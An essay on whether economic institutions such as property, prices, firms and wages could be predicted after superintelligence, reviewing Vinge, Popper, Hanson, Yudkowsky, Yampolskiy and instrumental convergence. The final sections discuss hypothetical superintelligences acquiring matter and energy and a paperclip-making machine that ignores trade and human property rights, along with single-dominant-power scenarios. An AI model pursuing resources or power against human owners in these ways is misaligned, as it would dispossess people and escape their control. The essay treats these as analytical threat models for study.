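# Predicting economic institutions in a world of minds far beyond human ones

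## What is being predicted, and about what kind of world

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical future point at which minds much more capable than human ones exist and drive further change. The best-known version of the idea comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth and said its cause would be the creation of "entities with greater-than-human intelligence". Many people who take the prospect seriously think nobody can predict the world such minds would make. Others argue, often in detail, about whether that world would have property, prices, firms, wages and governments, and who would own what.

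This disagreement is partly about words. People who say that "nothing is predictable after the singularity" and people who say that "property will survive it" often mean different things by both "singularity" and "property".

### Three claims under one word

In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that writers were using "singularity" for at least three separate claims. The first is that technological progress will at some date become extremely fast. The second is that superintelligence will exist, meaning minds that far exceed the best humans in nearly every field of thought. The third is that people living today cannot know what will happen beyond some point. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but it was unclear which of them belonged to the definition. If progress became extremely fast and superintelligence arrived, but the results were fairly predictable, one could say either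 that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom thought the choice between these descriptions was purely verbal but still worth settling, because a definition that includes unpredictability discourages people from trying to predict.

The claims can be made separately. *Against the singularity hypothesis* states the speed claim without relying on either of the others. In that version, the growth of some quantity will accelerate, and the acceleration will produce a discontinuity in human history. Economists can model that. Sandberg (2009) reviewed the existing models and found that even small increasing returns (where doubling the inputs more than doubles the output) tend to produce radical growth, and that growth would probably become extremely rapid if mental capital could be copied like software. Right or wrong, these are predictions about what lies beyond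 the supposed barrier. Bostrom also gave an example of rapid progress without superintelligence. Machines that assemble goods atom by atom would make progress very fast by present standards, but human engineers would still need years to design most of the things worth making.

The knowledge claim differs from the others because it concerns the forecaster more than the world. LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* holds that the results of superintelligence would be unpredictable in a way that differs in kind from the results of earlier technologies. Vinge took a milder position, at least when pressed. The economist Robin Hanson organised a debate on Vinge's idea and quotes Vinge's reply in *Singularity* (Hanson 1998). In it, Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively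 less understandable" than those of the past. This falls well short of calling the future unknowable, and Vinge admitted that he enjoyed speculating about what comes afterwards. Hanson was exasperated and complained that "singularity" now seemed to mean only that big changes will come with superhuman minds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later sorted the believers into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007): accelerating change (technology feeds on itself), the event horizon (Vinge's view that the future is unpredictable) and the intelligence explosion (smarter minds build still smarter ones). The mild forms of the three support one another, but the strong forms conflict. For example, predicting the technology of 2099 from a smooth curve assumes both that the future is predictable and that smarter minds would not bend the curve upwards.

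The safest definition of the Singularity is the arrival and influence of minds greater than human ones, which leaves open how fast it would happen and how predictable it would be.

### Why economists took up the question

For decades, minds far beyond human ones were a subject for computer scientists, philosophers and novelists. Many economists took it up in 2025 and 2026, partly because they had begun to think they might have to plan for such minds, and partly because they had found ways to state the subject as an ordinary problem of scarce resources. In *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for a US National Bureau of Economic Research volume on transformative AI, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work and asks what happens to wages. He puts the combined capacity of the world's computers at about 10^15 operations per second in 1980, 10^18 in 2007 and, on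 an estimate from 2023, 10^21. By the range he cites for a human brain, the last figure equals the raw processing of between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives further reasons to expect a break with earlier rounds of automation: AI automates cognitive tasks, spreads easily across the globe, serves almost any purpose and matters to national security. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites work on rulers who confiscated their lenders' wealth and on when peoples raid each other and when they trade.

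Some of this work is about full automation, in which machines can do every task that people now do for pay. Restrepo explicitly distinguishes this from the Singularity, and in the chapter's model growth can continue exponentially without exploding to infinity. A result about wages under full automation may therefore hold in a world without superintelligence but fail in one where superintelligent agents rewrite the rules under which people earn wages. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) comes closer to describing that second world. Its formal definition of a "superintelligent economy" compares an agent's ability at verification, response and enforcement with that of the governing institutions.

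### What counts as an economic institution

The standard definition of institutions comes from the economic historian Douglass North. In *Institutions*, North (1991) calls them "the humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic, and social interaction". These include formal rules, such as laws and property rights, and informal ones, such as customs and taboos. In a Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, North (1993) adds the way people enforce the rules, and separates the rules from the players, which include firms. Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions?*, prefers "systems of established and prevalent social rules" and counts firms as institutions, along with money and law. Hodgson also argues that a law everybody ignores is no longer a rule in the relevant sense, which matters for forecasting.

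Here, an economic institution is a rule or organisation that determines who may use, trade or decide over resources, together with whatever enforces it. This definition includes firms, following Hodgson, and requires enforcement, following North. It drops North's word "humanly", which would exclude any arrangement that machines devised among themselves. Non-human participants are not new, since corporations already hold property and make contracts, as Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in arguing for similar rights for AIs.

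Property rights settle who may use a thing, keep others away from it and pass it on. Where nobody has these rights, people overuse the thing and neglect to improve it, since others would get the benefit. When ownership is split among too many people, the thing is underused, because any one owner can block a use that would benefit them all. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, cite both problems in favour of clear, individual, medium-sized holdings. Contract extends property through time by letting two parties bind themselves now to deliver later. Without it, trade would shrink towards immediate swaps.

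Prices reflect how scarce things are, and Goldstein and Salib distinguish between how they aggregate information and how they elicit it. A price aggregates information that already exists in many heads. It also elicits information, because buyers facing real goods at real prices make choices that reveal wants they could never have written down. On a stronger view, which Goldstein and Salib take from the economist Friedrich Hayek, this information does not exist until the buyer chooses. A large enough computer might replace prices in aggregating information but not in eliciting it. Money gives prices a common unit, and it lets people trade without having to find someone who both has what they want and wants what they have. It works because people accept it, expecting that others will too.

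Merton and Bodie (2004), in *The Design of Financial Systems*, restate Ronald Coase's 1937 explanation that firms exist because of transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them. If these costs were zero, individuals could contract with each other for every small task and a firm would add nothing. But North cites an estimate that transacting absorbed 45 percent of the gross national product of the United States in 1970. For some kinds of work it is therefore cheaper to put people under one management, and a forecast about firms is largely a forecast about these costs. North also remarks that a framework that rewards piracy will produce pirates, so a forecast about firms is also a forecast about the surrounding rules.

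Wage labour directs human effort to where it is worth most and gives most households their income. It could keep doing the first without the second. In Restrepo's model, people keep working for positive wages while labour's share of national income falls towards zero. The other institutions depend largely on the taxing state, which defines and enforces property rights, pays for goods that markets undersupply, and moves money to people for whom an extra dollar matters more.

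### Function, form and existing claims

Asking whether one of these institutions will "survive" raises up to three questions: whether its function will still be performed, whether its current form will last, and whether people will keep the particular claims they hold under it, such as a deed, a bank balance or a job.

Merton and Bodie based their theory of finance on the distinction between function and form. They treat functions as the "anchors" and use the theory to explain which institutions develop to perform them. For example, in some countries with traditional farming economies the family provides nearly all income in old age, while elsewhere the state does, or a mixture of state and private pensions. The best arrangement varies with demography, family structure and technology, and over time within a single country, but old people need an income under all of them. The theory takes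 the function as given, which is reasonable for pensions in the twenty-first century. Anyone predicting institutions after the Singularity would also need to argue that the function will persist, since minds that do not age have no use for a retirement income.

Property rights could survive without existing claims being honored. Suppose someone buys a share in an AI company in 2026. A later world might have excellent property rights, with every reactor and asteroid assigned to an owner and every other agent keeping off, and the share might still be worthless. The essay *on owning galaxies* raises this possibility for a world in which AIs respect one another's holdings and nobody else's. The 2026 share could be worthless even if companies, boards and newly issued shares also persisted.

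Claims can also outlast the form in which they are held. When twelve European countries replaced their national notes and coins with the euro in 2002, people kept their savings, which were converted from marks, francs and other currencies at fixed rates.

| Institution | Its form today | Claims people hold under it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Land registers, share registers, patents | A house, a shareholding |
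| Contract | Written terms that a court will enforce | A lease with six years to run |
| Prices | Posted or auctioned prices in national currencies | None: nobody owns a price |
| Money | Central-bank notes and bank deposits | The balance in an account |
| The firm | A company with shareholders and a board | Shares, bonds, seats on the board |
| Wage labour | Employment by the hour or month | A job, an accrued pension |
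| The taxing state | National governments with revenue offices | Benefits, government bonds |

Arguments in this field easily confuse claims in one column with claims in another. Goldstein and Salib avoid that mistake. They imagine a civilisation spread across space that still uses markets and elections, though its goods and services are almost unrecognisable, and they expect trade to rearrange whatever holdings people start with. But they are arguing about which institutions would serve the far future best, and those institutions need not come about. In North's view of history, people with bargaining power usually make the formal rules, and they make them to suit themselves.

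A similar caution applies to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which holds that markets will stay useful wherever scarcity, dispersed information and differing preferences persist. This forecast is conditional and leaves open how likely those conditions are. It also predicts only that markets will be useful, which is a weaker claim than that markets will exist.

### One power or many

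A forecast also has to specify how power is distributed. A single dominant power, or singleton, is an agent or coalition that no other can resist. It might be a machine, a government, or a company that controls machines. In a many-agent, or multipolar, world, several agents are powerful and none can overrule all the others.

A world with a single dominant power differs from a many-agent world in whether anyone can resist the strongest agent, and the number of minds matters little. A billion copies of one AI that always act together could be a single dominant power, while two evenly matched rivals make a many-agent world. Becoming a dominant power is harder than being first with a technology. The leader must be far enough ahead to stop rivals from catching up, able to detect their attempts, and willing to act. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not prevent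 the Soviet Union from building its own.

The same institution means different things under a single dominant power and among many agents. Contracts need at least two parties, and prices need buyers and sellers who can refuse. Under a single power, both might continue as tools of administration, much as a large company sets internal prices for its own divisions, and property would be whatever the power chose to leave in place. Among many agents, property can rest on each holder's ability to resist or retaliate against theft, or on an enforcer that the agents jointly maintain.

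The two worlds also need different methods of prediction. Bostrom suggested in 1998 that if several independent agents compete, economic rationality should let us predict some of their behaviour, though he suspected there might not be several. If there is only one, the outcome depends on its values, so the forecaster has to ask who will build it and what they will want. Neither definition specifies whether humans hold power. The powerful agents in a many-agent world may include no humans, and a single dominant power may be a human government.

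## The argument that nothing can be predicted

Vinge first met the problem as a writer of fiction. In his story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), scientists raise a chimpanzee to human intelligence. An obvious next story was about a human raised by the same amount. Vinge later recalled that when he tried something similar, John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In the 1980s Vinge used the difficulty in a plot about characters who emerge from a period outside time to find that humanity vanished while its technology was speeding up. They call the event the Singularity. Stewart Brand quotes their definition in the Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity*: "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". The characters add that those models are beyond human intelligence.

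### Vinge's case

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA symposium, extended this experience to everyone. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology will do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years in the future, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it soon, and even interplanetary empires seemed to belong to a time after humans. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030.

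Faster thinking alone would not produce the wall. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human one but much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a different quality. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog time, would ever reach a human insight. He guessed that strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit the task. This matters for economic institutions because property and contract assign rights to parties that remain the same from one day to the next.

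In interviews, Vinge put the conclusion more strongly. He told Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, that he had chosen the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". He explained why by comparing humans with animals. In a 2008 conversation that Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that a goldfish could not understand their interview. He told Wired (2012) that somebody could explain today's world to Mark Twain, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. People who lived before past inventions could have understood them if someone had explained them, as Twain could, but Vinge thought the next change would be as far beyond people as today's world is beyond a goldfish.

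Vinge never laid the argument out formally. Assembled from these texts, it runs as follows:

1. Minds much more capable than human ones will exist.
2. Those minds will drive most of the change that follows.
3. To predict what a world will be like, a forecaster must understand the minds that drive change in it.
4. Humans cannot understand minds much more capable than their own, just as goldfish cannot understand humans.
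5. Therefore humans cannot predict what the world will be like once such minds exist.

Anyone who asks about the world after the Singularity assumes that minds far beyond human ones will exist and drive change. The remaining questions are whether prediction requires understanding, and whether humans would understand those minds as little as goldfish understand humans.

### Popper's older argument

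The philosopher Karl Popper had reached a similar conclusion without imagining superior minds. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked the belief, held by Marx among others, that history follows laws that let social scientists predict its course. His preface argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history. Popper supported the claim about knowledge by arguing that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because any attempt would succeed only after the event. For example, a physicist in 1890 who foresaw special relativity in enough detail to trace its consequences would have discovered the theory fifteen years early.

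Vinge and Popper both argue that forecasters fail because they lack knowledge that will exist only in the future. Vinge thinks humans could not understand this knowledge even if someone gave it to them, whereas Popper thinks they could understand it but have not discovered it yet. Popper's argument therefore applies at any time, both to readers in 1957 and to a society of superintelligences, which could not predict its own future discoveries either.

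This makes Popper's argument harder to escape, but it also shows how little such an argument rules out. If ignorance of future discoveries made all prediction impossible, prediction would always have been impossible. Popper thought his argument fully compatible with predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, and gave economic theories as an example. A forecast that a rent ceiling far below the market rent will cause a shortage of flats does not depend on what physicists learn next year. Popper's premise is only that knowledge strongly influences history, so nobody can foretell the parts of history that depend on new knowledge. A forecaster still has to find out which parts those are.

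### Yudkowsky's version of 1998

The most forceful claim that nothing can be predicted came from Yudkowsky, then a teenager writing about how to build AI, in the 1998 debate *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Hanson invited 34 people to comment, and thirteen did. Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists.

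Yudkowsky based his argument on where people's expectations come from, and barely used the comparison with animals. When people imagine an unfamiliar future, they change one thing about the world they know and assume the rest stays the same. Those assumptions are generalisations from what they have observed. Yudkowsky argued that the causes of those observations ultimately lie in evolution, in the physics of everyday objects, or in game theory (the study of how agents choose when the outcome depends on one another's choices) as it applies to mortals. He thought none of these would survive.

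Evolution would no longer apply because a superintelligent designer could overrule whatever natural selection had produced. Everyday physics would no longer apply either, because Yudkowsky considered it wasteful. A basketball in flight, he argued, uses an astronomical number of particles to carry out one simple calculation, and a superintelligence would use the same matter as a computer. On game theory, he asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources, or even more than one agent.

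These questions are fundamental to economics, and a forecaster who predicts property, contracts or prices has assumed answers to them, often without noticing. He proposed that anyone who wants to argue about life after the Singularity must be able to program the argument into an AI that starts as a blank slate. A forecast that depends on human vanity, fatigue or fear of death would fail this test unless someone could show that the new minds share those traits.

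Yudkowsky's version does not show that nothing can be predicted, though. Doubting that there will be several agents or limited resources does not establish that there will be one agent or unlimited resources. He also made confident predictions in the same piece, where he expected the transition to be rapid and complete and wrote of the Earth and Sun being reshaped into computing elements. That year, in *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he also published a page of what he called educated guesses about life after the Singularity.

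He later changed his mind and came to think that one can expect a smarter agent to achieve its aims without being able to say how, which is now called Vingean uncertainty. LessWrong's answer to the event-horizon thesis is similar. Only a superintelligence could predict everything a superintelligence would do, but it does not follow that humans can predict nothing about it.

### Are humans the goldfish?

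Hanson disputed the comparison with animals, which assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale and that each is incomprehensible to those far enough below it. He thought theories of language, logic and computation suggest a sharp line between restricted systems, which can handle only a few kinds of problem, and general ones, which can express almost any claim and work through its consequences. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of understanding anything in the abstract. Humans have crossed that line, so a further rise in intelligence need not create the same gap again. Hanson accepted that people might need new concepts to understand the new minds, but saw little reason to think nobody could explain those concepts to them. He noted that people had learned a good deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought.

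Damien Sullivan, another contributor, made the point by comparing minds to computers. A computer with a large memory can do things that one with a small memory cannot, but they differ from each other much less than any computer differs from a wristwatch. He thought human minds were already like computers rather than wristwatches. He accepted that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory to hold, but believed that a broad-minded person could follow anything a superior mind did, given time and data.

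Humans might be able to understand the new world given time and data, but a forecaster has neither. Vinge told Orban that the robotics researcher Hans Moravec raised a similar objection when Vinge used the word "singularity" at a conference in 1982. Moravec said that he intended to ride the curve of progress himself and that it would be quite clear to him what was going on. Vinge granted that his claims might be moot if people became smarter along the way. But a future, enhanced Moravec who understands events as they happen can't help someone writing in 1982 or 2026. Showing that humans could understand the new world once someone explained it would refute the goldfish comparison but would not resolve Popper's difficulty.

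Vinge conceded more than his later interviews suggest. He wrote that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's point about general cognition, but offered considerations that gave him "an intuition against it". He still favoured the strong claim, but increasingly found a "more level-headed view" plausible. On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, with an enormously complicated society of unconscious processes beneath it. Such a being would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

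He also attached a 1996 essay that used the business corporation as a model for the world after humans, in an attempt to see past the opaque wall he had popularised. When a corporation loses to a competitor, its knowledge usually survives. Corporations also merge, split and constantly change size. He thought superhuman minds might do the same, forming very large selves for hard problems and then breaking up into smaller ones.

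Hanson said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and disputed the timing instead. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants a billion years from now might be very hard to imagine, but Vinge expected a change that large within a few years. Vinge argued by analogy that human thought outpaced natural selection because people can try things out in their heads, and that computers would run such trials faster still. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the previous hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed. He also objected that computers became enormously faster in the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress. This second objection has held up less well than the first, because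 computers in 1998 did almost none of the research themselves.

In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, Vinge again called the later world "intrinsically unknowable" to anyone living before the change. Two years later, in his slides for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he wrote only "less knowable/predictable than before". He seems to have believed the strong claim but retreated to the mild one whenever he had to defend it.

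### Does prediction require understanding?

Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the debate, argued that some prediction would be possible even if humans were as far below the new minds as insects are below humans. Insects understand nothing about people, but their behaviour contains a rough model of the world that also works on people. A butterfly treats a human as a large animal to avoid, which is often correct. Fleas and cockroaches have lived very successfully alongside humans. Finney thought people might likewise draw some simple conclusions about superior minds without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

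The example of insects is a good reply to the claim that nothing is predictable, but it is less comforting than it first appears. Natural selection fitted insects to their surroundings over a vast number of generations, by killing those whose behaviour did not work. Humans have no such history with superintelligences. A butterfly's instincts also don't protect it from a new pesticide, which is the event it would benefit most from predicting.

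Bostrom distinguished between imagining what it would be like to live in a certain future and predicting what would happen in it. A person may be unable to do the first and still predict a good deal. If the powerful minds of the future wanted as much pleasure as possible, for instance, nobody alive today could imagine their experiences, but one could predict that they would rearrange matter to produce more of them. Bostrom was also fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread through space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. That prediction may be wrong, but making it does not require understanding a superintelligence's thoughts. His larger proposal, to predict the future from the values of those who create superintelligence, is a separate method.

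Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, gave the most careful analysis, beginning with what "unpredictable" means. An event is predictable to some degree whenever there are grounds for thinking some outcomes more likely than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence strongly suggested he would. To call the future after the Singularity fully unpredictable is to say that nobody has grounds for thinking any outcome more likely than any other.

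He then divided Vinge's position into three hypotheses. The "Dominant AI" hypothesis is that machines will take over every area in which human superiority has mattered. The "Incomprehensibility" hypothesis is that, if they do, nobody can make predictions beyond that point. The "Defeatist" hypothesis is that new technology will achieve anything the laws of physics permit, so trying to predict is pointless. Nielsen found the first hypothesis highly questionable. Either humans or bacteria could be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition, and superintelligent machines might occupy some niche that people hardly use.

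Nielsen argued that people could rule out some futures even if machines did dominate. Faster-than-light communication is very unlikely, because under relativity it would allow messages into the past. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics that had been available since the 1920s. People can thus discover limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be. Nielsen also cited a mathematical proof that no conventional computer, however cleverly programmed, can efficiently solve every case of Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous logic circuit from a compressed description of it. Vinge had once suggested that any goal would be attainable after the Singularity if humans could state it and objectively measure success. He accepted that Nielsen's examples showed otherwise.

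### How much of this reaches institutions?

Nielsen himself was not sure that one could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve. The twentieth century had shown how hard such forecasts are even within existing society.

Physical limits rule out some institutions but leave many others possible. No signal can travel faster than light, and the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so a central authority on Earth would wait over eight years for a reply to any order it sent there. It could not closely supervise a settlement at that distance. The settlement could still have its own markets, its own dictator, or a copy of the central authority with orders to behave as the original would.

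Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, thought institutions would keep the future recognisable. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to change the world, and that most of these would be slower than it. Firms had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work around them. He concluded that a superintelligence would join the existing economy and speed it up gradually.

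Of these arguments, only More's bears directly on firms and markets, but he assumes much of what a forecaster wants to know. A superintelligence has to work at the pace of existing organisations only while it depends on them. More made an exception for a world in which advanced robots and molecular manufacturing arrive first. Vinge raised the same problem in his reply to the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, who had also expected the new minds to rely on everyone else. Vinge thought they would soon have their own infrastructure and little need of the people who stayed behind. More's prediction is therefore best read as a conditional one, that existing organisations will slow and shape the change as long as superintelligences depend on them. He did not estimate how long that would be.

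### The cost of believing it

Some replies concerned the effects of accepting unpredictability. Bostrom pointed out that "nothing can be predicted" is a very strong claim, since it means both that humans know little about the later world and that they cannot learn more. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because they could not anticipate how any present action would affect what came after. Sandberg complained that people ended discussions by announcing that nothing could be predicted, much as a believer might invoke the will of God, and that the habit encouraged helplessness. Hanson added that some of Vinge's admirers rebuked others for even attempting analysis, and asked Vinge to rebuke those admirers.

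A true belief can be discouraging, so these are not evidence that the claim is false. But Bostrom's point does show that people who hold the belief and also give advice, as Vinge did, are inconsistent. In his 1993 essay, Vinge asks whether people can guide events so as to survive, and compares humanity to someone who can choose how to start an avalanche. The choice is worth making only if some starting conditions are more likely than others to lead to a good result, and anyone who believes that is making a prediction. Vinge more or less admitted this in 1998, when he wrote that if the transition was slow, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death".

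### The premise that fails

Vinge's case is weakest where it assumes that a forecaster must understand the minds that drive change. Some features of a future world depend on physical limits, and others may depend on what its inhabitants want or on how many of them compete. A forecaster can reason about each of these without following a superior mind's thoughts. The goldfish comparison is easier to defend, though Hanson argued better than Vinge did, because he gave a reason to think that humans could understand such minds in principle and Vinge answered with an intuition. But even if Vinge was right about the goldfish, that would show only that humans cannot predict the features that depend on a superior mind's thoughts.

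The argument still rules out predicting most of the form that institutions would take. A Florentine banker in 1400 could reasonably have predicted that merchants would go on wanting to spread their risks, but could not have described an index fund, because several of the ideas behind it did not exist yet. This is Popper's difficulty, and it arises even without superintelligence. Minds that invent faster would produce such surprises more often. Forecasts of a particular legal device or type of company are therefore much less reliable than forecasts of the problems that people or machines will need to solve.

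Yudkowsky's questions are also worth keeping, as a check on each forecast. Someone who predicts that property will last should state whether the prediction assumes several agents, conflicting aims and scarce resources, and should defend each assumption without appealing to how people behave. Vinge (2005) gave similar practical advice in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*. He told his audience not to trust any extrapolated trend or "single grand projection", and to work out several credible scenarios and watch for early signs of each. He admitted that this would not cover every surprise.

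## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

Campbell's rejection letter to Vinge eventually led to a rule about fiction. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* records Yudkowsky's wording of it, which says that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author who really knew how such a character would think would be just as smart. (Arbital is an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend.) Authors can partly get around this by spending months on a puzzle that a character solves in seconds, or by putting the means of solving it into an earlier chapter, though these tricks are better at portraying fast thinking than deep thinking.

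Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the rule to real agents, stating that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers were far weaker players, so they could not have predicted its exact moves, but they knew it would try to win.

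The rule does not cover very simple games. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that in tic-tac-toe, a person who has learned the basic strategies can always hold a flawless opponent to a draw. The rule also assumes that the forecaster has no machine to help. As one reader of Arbital objected, a person could in principle predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its program on paper, but the calculation would take far too long to be useful. Predicting a weaker player is much easier. *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* describes a model that estimates the probability of each human move from a computer's evaluation of the position and the player's rating.

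### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the rule into a formal result. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
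2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

This rules out predicting all of a superintelligence's decisions exactly, but not predicting some of them or what kind of decision it will make. Yampolskiy accepts that forecasters could still do better than chance, and compares them to people who predict an ordinary physical process without tracking its atoms. He ends the paper by predicting that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals.

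A mind that is smarter overall isn't necessarily better at every judgement. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces that can accomplish nothing. A human can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human player, rates White as clearly winning until its search nears the point where the rules allow a draw, after fifty moves without progress.

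For economic institutions, the proof means that nobody could list in advance the exact terms a superintelligence would offer in every deal. It doesn't cover whether a superintelligence would make deals at all.

### Twenty moves and one result

At the start of a chess game, White has 20 legal moves. A spectator who knows only the rules might give each a 5% chance. Exactly one of the 20 will occur, so events given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time. This makes the forecast well calibrated, but it is nearly useless. If White had 20 options on each of 40 turns, the spectator would give any particular sequence of White's moves a chance of about 1 in 10^52.

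The same spectator can be almost certain who will win, given the players' ratings. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system that estimates players' strength from their past results. If the stronger player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For equal players the formula gives 0.5. For a gap of 400 points it gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and for 800 points it gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The figures for large gaps are approximate, since weaker players have done somewhat better in practice than Elo's original model predicted. But the formula needs no information about openings or tactics, only a record of results among the same group of players.

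Yudkowsky came to this position after 1998. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how, as an agent becomes more capable, observers become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about where those actions will lead. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, gives an everyday example in which a local friend drives a visitor to the airport in a strange city. The visitor cannot predict a single turn, and may not know where in the city the drive begins, but can confidently predict arriving at the airport. This requires believing that the friend wants to get there, can plan a route and knows the roads.

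In *seq rerun belief in intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a reader objected that nobody can predict one fair coin toss, yet about half of a large number of tosses will come up heads, and coins are not intelligent. So a predictable total from unpredictable steps is not enough to prove intelligence. But a friend driving to the airport will take another road if one is closed and still get there, whereas a coin that has landed heads ten times is no more likely to land tails next. We can be confident about the result a smarter agent will reach only to the extent that we have evidence that it has that aim and can correct course to achieve it.

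### What a surprising move means

Arbital illustrates the difference between skill and noise with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose an amateur plays Deep Blue and, before each of the program's moves, assigns a probability to every legal option. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities, so the amateur's forecast for any single move is the same for both programs. But the amateur expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. Both expectations can be reasonable because the amateur lacks the computing power to work out what the separate move forecasts imply for a whole game.

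Suppose the opponent makes a move that the amateur thought very unlikely. If the opponent is RandomBlue, it has probably drawn a bad move, and the amateur should expect to win sooner. If it is Deep Blue, the amateur should expect to do worse than before, because the move is probably stronger than the amateur realised. Deep Blue picks the move that its search rates highest, so it must have rated this one above the amateur's favourite.

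People could read strange institutions in the same way. If highly capable agents stopped writing contracts, an observer should suspect that they had found a better way to make promises binding, rather than assume that their economy was breaking down. But observers who take every oddity as a sign of skill will never notice incompetence, or their own mistake about what the agents want. Institutions have no final position to settle the matter, as a chess game does, so an observer would need some other check, such as whether the agents still deliver what they promise.

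### When nobody knows the goal

We know that Deep Blue's goal is to win at chess, but we don't know what a superintelligence would want. One response is to look for steps that would help with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, compares such steps to refuelling, which almost all drivers need to do at some point, wherever they are going.

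Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* describes a traveller who lands on a distant planet and finds a huge structure of metal pipes, crossed by superconducting cables that carry high-voltage current. The traveller doesn't know whether it makes cars or computers. But efficient manufacturing often means moving material around. The best size and route for a pipe would stay the same, so a builder would want a hard material that keeps its shape. Most large projects also need energy, and a superconducting cable seems an efficient way to carry it. Builders with very different goals would want these things, so the traveller doesn't need to know what the structure is for to conclude that somebody designed it.

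A forecaster uses the same reasoning in the other direction, by asking whether the best plans for most goals have something in common. As a rough standard, Arbital suggests calling a type of plan convergent if it seems to include the best findable plan for at least 90% of the goals that a computer program of between 20 and 1,000 bits could specify, leaving out goals too hard to compute. Nobody can carry out this count, but the standard makes the claim more precise. Acquiring matter and energy seems to qualify, since it would help a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, make diamonds or fill the galaxy with happy people. Even a machine that wants only to keep a button pressed could use more resources to build a fortress around the button.

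A plan that would work is a poor prediction if the agent has a better one. Someone going to San Francisco has no reason to buy a $20,000 plane ticket when a $400 one would get them there. Broad predictions are safer than narrow ones, so "it will acquire resources" is a better forecast than "it will mine with pickaxes". But a narrow plan can set a minimum for how well a capable agent should do. If people can see a way for an unopposed paperclip-making machine to produce 10^55 paperclips, they should expect it to produce at least that many, by that method or a better one.

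Arbital uses this argument to reject "trade with humans and obey property rights" as a convergent plan, since the machine could probably make more paperclips by doing neither. But the example assumes that nobody can oppose the machine, and much of the dispute about property is over whether anyone can.

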